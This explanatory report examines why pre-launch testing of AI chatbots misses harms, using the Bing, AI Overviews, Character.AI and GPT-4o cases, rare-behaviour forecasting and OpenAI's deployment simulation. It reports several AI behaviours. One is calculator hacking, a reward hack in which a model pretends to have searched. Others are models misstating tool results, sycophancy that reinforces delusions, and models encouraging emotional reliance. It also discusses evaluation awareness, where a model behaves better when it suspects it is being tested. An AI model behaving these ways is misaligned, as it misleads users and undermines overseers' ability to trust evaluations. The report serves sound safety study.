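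In 2024 Character.AI treated the problem as sexual content, which a filter can look for in individual messages. The 2025 change removed open-ended conversation itself, even when it contained no forbidden content. That is a reasonable response to harm that builds up over many messages. It suggests that the company no longer thought filtering was enough, though pressure from courts and regulators could also explain the decision.

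The time to detection is hard to establish because press reports disagree on whether Setzer died in 2023 or 2024, and any harm from the conversations would have begun before his death. The response can be dated, and about 13 months passed between the changes of October 2024 and the end of open-ended chats for minors.

The ban's success depends on the company being able to tell who is under 18. It planned to combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban, while others questioned the age checks and whether the chatbots posed wider dangers. If the system mistook a teenager for an adult, that teenager would keep the access that the company had judged unsuitable for minors. The number of restricted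 accounts would not show how well the checks work, because it leaves out the minors they missed.

### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users, and removed GPT-4o and several other models. VentureBeat reports that by the weekend all Pro subscribers had GPT-5 and the rollout to everyone else was nearly complete.

OpenAI had tested GPT-5's replies for sycophancy, but many of the complaints were about losing the old model, GPT-4o, to which some people had become deeply attached. Within 24 hours, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for customers on the $20-a-month Plus plan.

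It is unclear how much of the anger came from attachment, because people who wanted GPT-4o back might have missed its personality or might have wanted correct answers. Users also reported basic mistakes in mathematics and logic, and the system that chose a suitable version of GPT-5 for each question had failed for part of a day, which Altman said made the model seem "way dumber".

Altman's later remarks are more informative than the volume of complaints. He said that OpenAI had been following users' attachment to particular models "for the past year or so", that it had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, and that removing the old models abruptly had been a mistake. He also said that a "small percentage" of users might have delusions reinforced or their long-term wellbeing undermined. He gave no figure, but even one in a thousand weekly users would have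 been 700,000 people.

OpenAI could have kept both models available for a while, since it still offered the older ones to software developers through its paid interface. Limited computing capacity may have influenced its choice, as Altman warned of a "severe capacity challenge" when more people used the models that reason at length. But the company could have announced a retirement date in advance without using any more capacity.

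OpenAI responded to the complaint within a day by restoring GPT-4o, which eased users' distress at suddenly losing it. But GPT-4o was more sycophantic than GPT-5 in OpenAI's own tests, and the users most attached to it were presumably among the most eager to return. Restoring it therefore also prolonged any harm the attachment was causing. OpenAI did not permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

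### The cases side by side

| Case | Who gained access | Checks or warnings beforehand | Who noticed, and when | What the company changed | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Over 1 million people in two weeks, from a waitlist | Red-teaming from late summer 2022; a similar complaint in November 2022, not authenticated | Users, in about a week | Five turns per session, later raised to 15 | It ended very long sessions; rate of hostile replies not disclosed |
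| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Hundreds of millions in the first week, by Google's forecast | Red-teaming, typical queries, live traffic, billions of trial uses | Users, within days | More than a dozen technical changes | Probably, for jokes and forum posts; health errors continued; error rates before and after not disclosed |
| Character.AI, 2024–2025 | Teenagers could chat openly until 25 November 2025 | Harm not tied to a single release | A family's lawsuit in October 2024; start of harm unclear | Limits on sexual content, then no open-ended chat for under-18s | Depends on the age checks |
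| GPT-5 and the removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Nearly all of about 700 million weekly users within days | Sycophancy tests of the new model; about a year of following users' attachment | Users, within a day | GPT-4o restored to Plus subscribers | It met the complaint but brought back a more sycophantic model |

The table includes only failures that became public, so it cannot show how often pre-launch testing misses a harm. That would require counting the launches that went well and the faulty versions that tests stopped, and companies rarely announce either. The fast detection times are also misleading, because rude or ridiculous replies are easy to notice and share as screenshots. Slower harms that no journalist or lawyer has taken up are missing from the table, and nobody knows how many there are.

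### What the companies could have known

Little of this was wholly unforeseen. The best candidates for a complete surprise are the way people used Bing and the question Google received about rocks. Microsoft's testers were examining a search assistant, so they understandably might not have chatted with it for two hours for fun. Google's testers worked partly from typical queries, which by definition exclude a question that almost nobody asks.

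The broader faults were already familiar, however. Microsoft had known since Tay that users would provoke a chatbot and publish the result. Google had ranked web pages for 25 years and knew that they included satire and bad forum advice. Testers could have checked whether its system recognised jokes without guessing the exact question about rocks, and a few dozen silly searches might have shown that it could not.

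The evidence that OpenAI foresaw the risk of removing GPT-4o comes from its own chief executive. The company knew that some users were strongly attached to particular models, but it misjudged how strong the reaction would be and removed the models without notice. The evidence against Microsoft is weaker and consists of an unauthenticated forum post and a newspaper's account of a private warning. As summarised, that warning was about rushing the model and did not predict declarations of love.

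Character.AI had introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors by October 2024, so it knew by then that they were a danger. It left open-ended chat available to teenagers for another year. This does not prove that it expected further harm, because it may have believed the filters would be enough, but it had been alerted to the possibility of serious harm to a teenager.

Google, by contrast, expected some wrong answers and puts a notice under its overviews saying that they may contain mistakes. Accepting a known error rate can be defensible, since ordinary web pages are often wrong too, but it is harder to defend for medical questions, where Google had already identified a need for stronger protection.

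AI Overviews are also the best candidate for a harm that appears only at scale, and Google argued roughly this when it said there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". But if Google missed a fault that occurred once in 7 million uses, lack of volume was not the reason. People had already used the feature billions of times in Search Labs, and such a fault would have turned up about 140 times in every billion uses.

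Other differences between the trial and the launch may explain more. The trial's users were volunteers, who may have asked different questions from the general public. The launch version used a new model, so some lessons from the trial may not have applied to it. After the first absurd answers spread, people also began typing nonsense to get more of them, which few had reason to do during the trial.

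### Rapid growth or a poor launch decision?

User growth explains very little about Bing's problem. Users found it in the first week, when the audience was small for consumer software, and a few hundred people chatting for an evening would probably have found it too. Microsoft launched without a limit on session length, added a short one within about two weeks, and then raised it as it learned more. It could have launched with the short limit. The waitlist did help, because it kept the number of people exposed far below Bing's full audience.

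The Character.AI case also does not depend on growth. A larger audience may have meant more vulnerable teenagers, but a chatbot can harm a teenager in an app with only a thousand users. The important decisions were to let minors form open-ended relationships with characters and to keep allowing this after the first lawsuit.

OpenAI's decision to remove GPT-4o overnight hurt people who relied on the model, and it would have hurt the same kind of user even if ChatGPT had been a tenth of the size. The size of the audience determined how many people lost the model, and therefore how loud the protest was.

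The case for blaming rapid growth is strongest for AI Overviews. With a very large audience, more people ask odd questions or try to trick the system, and even a low error rate produces many wrong answers a day. But Google already had that audience, and it chose to expand the feature from volunteers to everyone in the United States within about a week. If it had first opened the feature to a few million ordinary searchers, it would have reached people who had not signed up for an experiment, and drawn some of the same mockery, while far fewer people were seeing the answers.

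## Why does testing before launch miss harms?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all tested their products before launch and still missed faults that users found within days. Some faults are too rare for a test to catch. This is a common explanation for such misses, and whether it applies can be checked with simple arithmetic. Other harms would escape a test of any size, because nobody has defined them or because they take weeks of conversation to develop.

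### What a clean test proves

If a company runs n independent, representative tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

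A thousand clean tests therefore put the upper bound at about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be zero, but a fault that occurs on average once in every 1,000 uses would have a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the tests.

Suppose a harm affects one user in a million each week. If a company simulates 10,000 user-weeks, each covering one person's use of the product for a week, the harm has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 3 million user-weeks. ChatGPT's weekly users sent roughly 30 messages each per week in August 2025. At that rate, 3 million user-weeks would contain about 90 million messages, and a person or a classifier would have to check the replies.

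After launch, users generate that much activity very quickly. The table shows how soon the first case would occur with different numbers of users if the risk to each user stayed the same.

| Weekly users | Expected cases per week | Average time to first case |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 weeks |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 week |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | about 8 minutes |

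Time to detection could be much longer than any of these figures, because the first person harmed may tell nobody and the company may treat an early complaint as a one-off.

A product can also have many rare faults. If 500 different faults each affect one user in a million per week, about one user in 2,000 will run into one of them each week. A test of 10,000 user-weeks would produce about five failures, probably all different, and reviewers could dismiss each as a one-off.

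### Why real tests do worse than this

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that somebody notices every failure. Real tests usually fall short on all three.

The least obvious problem is that test prompts may not be independent. A company might write 100 scenarios and produce 100 rewordings of each. If the rewordings of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the 10,000 prompts carry little more information than 100 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 10,000.

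Replies within a conversation are related in the same way. For *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors at Microsoft for eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or offering to substitute for human relationships. In one set of long conversations, these behaviours occurred together and persisted from one reply to the next far more often than they would have if replies were independent. A thousand conversations of 20 replies each may therefore amount to closer to 1,000 independent tests than 20,000.

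Test prompts also differ from real messages. The people who write or choose them may not think like the product's users. Companies also pick hard prompts on purpose, because a test that every model passes cannot show which model is better. OpenAI built its October 2025 mental health evaluations this way and warned that their error rates did not represent average traffic. A high failure rate on such a test overstates the rate in ordinary messages. Even a low rate is only partly reassuring, because hard prompts can still leave out problems that users actually have.

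Finally, the scorer can miss a failure. On human-labelled replies, the best detector from Akpinar and colleagues found about 76% of the instances, averaged over the eight behaviours. If a scorer like that finds no failures in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.9/n instead of 3/n. Even with a perfect scorer, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, could make the results misleading.

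### Forecasting failures before they happen

A test with no failures can still be informative, because a model does not give the same reply every time. It may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this variation to forecast failures among far more prompts than they had tested.

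For each prompt, the researchers estimated an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply shows the harmful behaviour. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that this rise follows a regular pattern. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the negative logarithm of the highest probability by the same constant. They estimated that constant from the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test and used it to predict the highest probability for larger numbers of prompts.

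Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative base-10 logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, so the constant is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts, which is a chance of roughly 1 in 460. Dividing by 1.5 again gives about 1.8 for 100,000 prompts, or roughly 1 in 60. Even if the company saw no harmful reply in its test of 1,000 prompts, it can expect at least one prompt after launch to produce harmful replies fairly often.

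To check the method, the team had a language model write many prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

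The average forecast error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have missed by more than a thousandfold. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the worst ones.

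Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. For example, if 30,000 prompts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 95%. A company that looked only for prompts that reliably produce harmful replies would miss this risk.

Most of the forecasts estimated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or a revealing keyword, which takes little computation. In a more realistic check, the team sampled at least 100 full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. That check needed at least a million replies, though the researchers suggest ways to reduce the computation.

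The method's most important assumption is that prompts after launch come from the same source as the test prompts and differ only in number. This can fail because attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. They suggest building tests from past usage or small beta trials. Such tests would help with familiar uses but less with new ones.

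The researchers also could not check their forecasts at the scale of a popular chatbot. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while ChatGPT receives billions of messages a day. The method also requires a yes-or-no definition of failure, which is straightforward for forbidden instructions but much harder for a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

### Harms that more prompts would not reveal

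A larger test helps only if someone has decided what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a harm that ChatGPT's safeguards did not yet cover. In its example, a user enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock because they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might subtly reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

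The company's first safeguards focused on acute self-harm, which this user doesn't mention. An evaluation that tested only for self-harm would pass the reply, even if it included ten million similar prompts.

Choosing what to measure involves judgement as well as evidence. Akpinar and colleagues selected behaviours that had a plausible route to harm, were narrow enough to label reliably and were visible in a single reply. These criteria make sense for building a detector, but the last one excludes harms that can't be seen in any single reply. The researchers say their list is not exhaustive.

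Testing can also miss harms that appear only when separately tested changes ship together. Ten changes can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The usual solution is to test the exact version that the company plans to release, including its system prompt and filters. OpenAI evaluated the combined model in April 2025, but it had no sycophancy evaluation that could have stopped the launch.

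Memory makes it harder to define the exact version of a product, because a tester with a new account and a user with a year of saved conversations can send the same message and get different replies. A company can try each test prompt with only a few of the possible user histories.

Signs of danger may also be spread across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless alone but worrying alongside something the user wrote in an earlier chat. A test that gives the model one chat at a time cannot show whether the model would connect the two.

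Averages can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a vulnerable state, and the model fails 5% of those people and nobody else. The overall failure rate is one in 20,000, and a test of 10,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 60% chance of showing no failures. A test of just 100 vulnerable users would almost certainly show at least one. But a company cannot casually recruit people in crisis, so it has to rely on clinicians' advice or simulated patients.

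Testing before launch may miss harms to vulnerable people, who may differ from the average tester in how they write and form beliefs. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out that people with psychosis or mania may write in unusual ways, and that models are less reliable when a message is unlike their training data. People with psychosis also tend to form overconfident beliefs on little evidence. Two of the researchers had met patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use seemed to follow a similar pattern, though such cases can't establish what caused the illness.

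The model may also respond differently to distressed users. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher which found that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic, particularly when users disclose a vulnerability. If that is right, a sycophancy test with emotionally neutral prompts will underestimate how sycophantic the model is towards the people most at risk.

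### How a user and a chatbot reinforce each other

Cumulative harm is the hardest of these to test for, because it may result from the exchange as a whole. Dohnány and colleagues compare the process to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share and strengthen the same delusion. They do not claim that the chatbot believes anything.

In their account, a user might first mention a suspicion, such as that colleagues are plotting against them. A chatbot whose training rewarded agreeable answers treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and repeats the suspicion more firmly. Because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, firmer messages tend to produce firmer agreement. The user may also spend less time with people who would have disagreed.

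Small shifts in a user's beliefs can add up to a large change over many exchanges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is 10% confident in a false belief and that each exchange raises the odds by a tenth. Their confidence is 10.9% after one exchange, 22% after ten, and 93% after 50. A reviewer who scored the replies one by one would have no reason to pick out any of them, because each raised the odds by the same small proportion. A standard strict enough to fail them all would also fail many harmless friendly replies.

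Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were and discussed a worrying event at work, while the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia in the simulated user increased paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa.

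The experiment is useful evidence of how GPT-4o-mini adapts to its input, but because the users were simulated, it cannot show how real people's beliefs change. The researchers also told the chatbot which personas to adopt, including paranoid ones, so the experiment does not measure how often an ordinary chatbot would start such a loop. They acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative and that nobody knows how common the process is.

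In a small study, Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 adults in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. One could not remember how this had begun and noticed it only when a conversation upset them. Participants valued the support, which was cheap and always available. Some also described dependence and one-sided validation, and kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks.

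The study had few participants, all of whom already used chatbots this way, so it cannot show how common dependence is. But it suggests that many possible tests would start too late. If an evaluation opens with a distressed message, the user has already gradually moved from homework or spreadsheets to confiding in the chatbot, so the evaluation cannot show how the product contributed to that change.

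Scores for single replies can still help if someone looks at how they accumulate. Akpinar and colleagues score each reply separately but propose tracking the scores over time, so that a long run of affectionate remarks may prompt a closer look even though one such remark matters little. However, their multi-turn test scenarios lasted at most six turns.

### The Raine case

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations than in short, common exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how many messages this took or how often it happened. It also admitted that some content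 had got past its filters, usually because a classifier had rated it as less serious than it was.

OpenAI wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had prompted the statement. In the same month, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT caused his death, which OpenAI disputes.

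Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that their son Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and confided suicidal thoughts to it late that autumn. His use allegedly rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his despair, drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They blame several features of GPT-4o, including its memory, which stored intimate personal details.

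Fortune (2025) also reports an allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Tech Policy Press adds that 181 of them scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.

If those counts are right, failure to recognise individual messages is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's classifier gave some of the messages very high scores, and according to Adam's parents, the company's systems tracked his decline without stopping it. A pre-launch test of the classifier alone could have gone well without showing what the product would do after ten flags or a hundred.

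Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* summarises OpenAI's court filing. The company denied causing Adam's death and attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to his misuse of the product, noting that its terms forbid users from seeking advice about suicide. It also said that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The chat logs OpenAI cited are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either account against them.

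KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that several similar lawsuits by other families were before a San Francisco court in December 2026.

The Raine case also leaves open whether better testing would have helped. OpenAI says its safeguards can degrade unintentionally, a fault that longer test conversations might have exposed. Adam's parents allege that the product worked as designed. They say that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped having the model refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it to stay in the conversation, then loosened its rules again in February 2025. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If the parents are right, a long test would have shown behaviour that the company had chosen, and the remedy would have been a different policy.

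### Tests of longer conversations

OpenAI has since reported better results. According to The Decoder, it said GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations after an update in October 2025.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported tests of another update, meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time. The test conversations imitated high-risk situations, and OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

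OpenAI did not publish the scores from before the update, but the size of the improvement limits how high they could have been, since no score can exceed 100%. The earlier score for long suicide and self-harm conversations was at most 67% if the 50% figure is a relative increase, or at most 50% if it means percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT had been giving an unsafe or unsuitable response in at least a third of these tests, months after OpenAI had claimed 95% reliability.

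The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI designed the later tests around challenging cases and the models may have differed. But a reader who knew only the first figure could easily have concluded that the company had almost solved the problem.

The update includes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless request as dangerous. OpenAI reported no meaningful user preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

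OpenAI did not say how many turns its long conversations had. The ten turns in the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues could take a few minutes, whereas Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours. A test can therefore be much longer than usual and still cover only the beginning of the kind of use that has caused concern.

Longer tests also cost more and provide less evidence than their size suggests. Running 10,000 conversations of 200 turns each requires two million replies, but these count as only 10,000 tests for a harm that appears over a whole conversation. If none of the conversations shows the harm, it could still occur in up to about 3 in 10,000. The company would also need to know whether a model playing a lonely person for 200 turns writes anything like a lonely person.

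### What red-teaming can and cannot show

Red-teaming can find rare failures because testers deliberately choose prompts that might cause them. Suppose a trick that makes a model give dangerous instructions would occur by chance once in a billion ordinary messages. A random test would need about three billion messages for a 95% chance of including it, but a tester who knows how earlier models failed might find it in an afternoon. Even a trick this rare is worth finding, because the first person to discover it after launch can publish it for others to use.

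This makes red-teaming a good way to find severe failures, but it does not measure how often they occur. The number of ways testers find around a safeguard depends partly on their skill and how much time they had. Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. The rule of three does not apply when a red team finds nothing, because the team's attempts were not a random sample of real use.

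Forecasting can make the search somewhat more efficient. Jones and colleagues used their method to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a weaker model or fewer from a better one. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. The overall gain is modest, but they were right 79% of the time when the choice mattered most, in settings where the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

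Red-teaming is less suited to finding harm that builds up over time. Akpinar and colleagues observe that an attack has an adversary, a clear criterion for success and an identifiable point of failure, while psychological risk can develop gradually without anyone intending it. A tester could pretend to be a lonely user for a month, but would have to guess how loneliness shapes the conversation, and pretending would not make the tester dependent on the chatbot.

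Dohnány and colleagues recommend testing with simulated patients and checking the results in ethically approved studies with real patients. They also accept that real conversations will always be more varied than any test. A company can still use red-teaming to find severe failures, then count how often they appear in a random sample that resembles real use. The most realistic prompts for that sample are those users have already sent.

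## Can a release be simulated before it happens?

In deployment simulation, a company replays real past conversations using an unreleased model to estimate how the model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four ChatGPT models.

The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, which is close enough to be useful. But across the 20 behaviours tracked for the newest model, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change.

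### Replaying old conversations

The company first draws a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest. Suppose someone spent five messages planning a household budget and then asked whether they could stop taking an expensive medicine. If that question were sampled, the company would keep the budget discussion and the question, but not ChatGPT's answer.

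The unreleased model then writes its own answer in a setting as close as possible to the live product. The company repeats this for many thousands of conversation openings, which produces a set of replies much like those users would have received if the new model had launched.

Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the company's list of known problems. The company adds any important ones to the list and finalises the instructions that a classifier will use to recognise each problem. If the classifier then finds a problem in 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

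After launch, the company runs the same classifier on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast. Most offline evaluations don't allow this check, because their prompts are deliberately difficult.

Even a forecast that passes the check can be wrong about the underlying harm. If the classifier consistently misses a problem, it will be missing from both counts, and they will still agree. The classifiers in this study were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, with separate instructions for each behaviour.

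### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing information that could identify users. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The researchers made their forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively, so GPT-5.4 was the stricter test.

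The researchers tracked 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hateful replies or replies that encourage a user's emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concerned honesty, for example whether the model reported finishing a task it had not finished.

The team registered its first forecasts with a research archive on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 launched. After the launch, it made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. According to Williams and colleagues, the team did not look at the production results until the following day, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts. But the revised forecasts came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to launch the model.

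The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing difficult-prompt tests, which use real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three model changes. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult-prompt tests did so in seven.

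Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective. Three of the six errors by the difficult-prompt tests concerned extremism. The tests had found no unsafe replies on that topic from any of the models, so they predicted no change. The simulation was right in eight of the remaining 14 comparisons, where rates changed less, and the difficult-prompt tests were right in nine.

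A company also sees only the predicted changes before launch, so it needs to know how often a large predicted change turns out to be real. Based on the paper's rounded rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in 7. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not a reliable measure of how much worse a problem will become.

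The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The results did not support it. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two approaches were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

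Williams and colleagues explain this partly by noting that many of the rates changed little, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight. But that comparison favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to be badly wrong for behaviours selected for having changed a lot.

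The individual forecasts varied greatly in quality. The table gives some of them, as the number of replies per 100,000 that showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Knowingly presenting false information as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
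| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate for tool results more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A forecast that assumed no change would have missed the increase.

The results for emotional reliance and delusional beliefs are more worrying for a consumer product. The forecasts for both were slightly below GPT-5.2's rates, but the actual rates rose. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common. The score of 12 out of 13 does not reflect this miss because the difficult-prompt comparison did not include emotional reliance.

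The simulation also predicted rates better than the difficult-prompt tests for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). This evidence is weaker than it looks because Williams and colleagues found and corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, one in their calculations for the difficult-prompt tests and the other in a GPT-5.2 rate. Both errors had favoured the simulation. The researchers published the results at each stage and advised against treating the final comparison as confirmatory.

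### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a minor deception that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but acted as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. The arithmetic may well be correct, but a user who believes the model looked something up may trust the answer too much.

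Williams and colleagues found that an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 launch would have revealed the behaviour before release. They knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period they studied. The evidence that the audit can find unknown problems therefore comes from a single, fairly common misbehaviour.

The simulation did much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do it. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The problem became more than three times as common as in GPT-5.2, although the forecast implied it would almost disappear.

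The error is too large to be due to chance. The study drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. In a replay of that size, the forecast rate would produce three or four such replies, while the real rate would produce about 70.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations using the same model. A perfect simulation would have given the same rates as real use, so any gap had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2 conversations, which showed how much the change in users' messages mattered.

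The environment was the main cause of the error for calculator hacking and of most of the other large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since corrected this.

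That is encouraging, because fixing software is easier than predicting what people will ask. It also shows that realistic prompts are not enough, since a model may behave differently in testing if its tools or settings differ slightly from those in the product.

### Does the model know it is a test?

A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it does in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. A survey, *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, lists making tests more like deployment as a possible remedy. Tests that replay conversations resemble deployment unusually closely.

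Williams and colleagues measured the effect by showing complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was real use or a test. This detector labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It gave the same label to 5.1% of simulated conversations and to between 99% and 100% of traditional evaluations.

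The researchers also looked for explicit mentions of being in an alignment evaluation in the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. They found such mentions in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of those in a set of tests designed to tempt the model into scheming.

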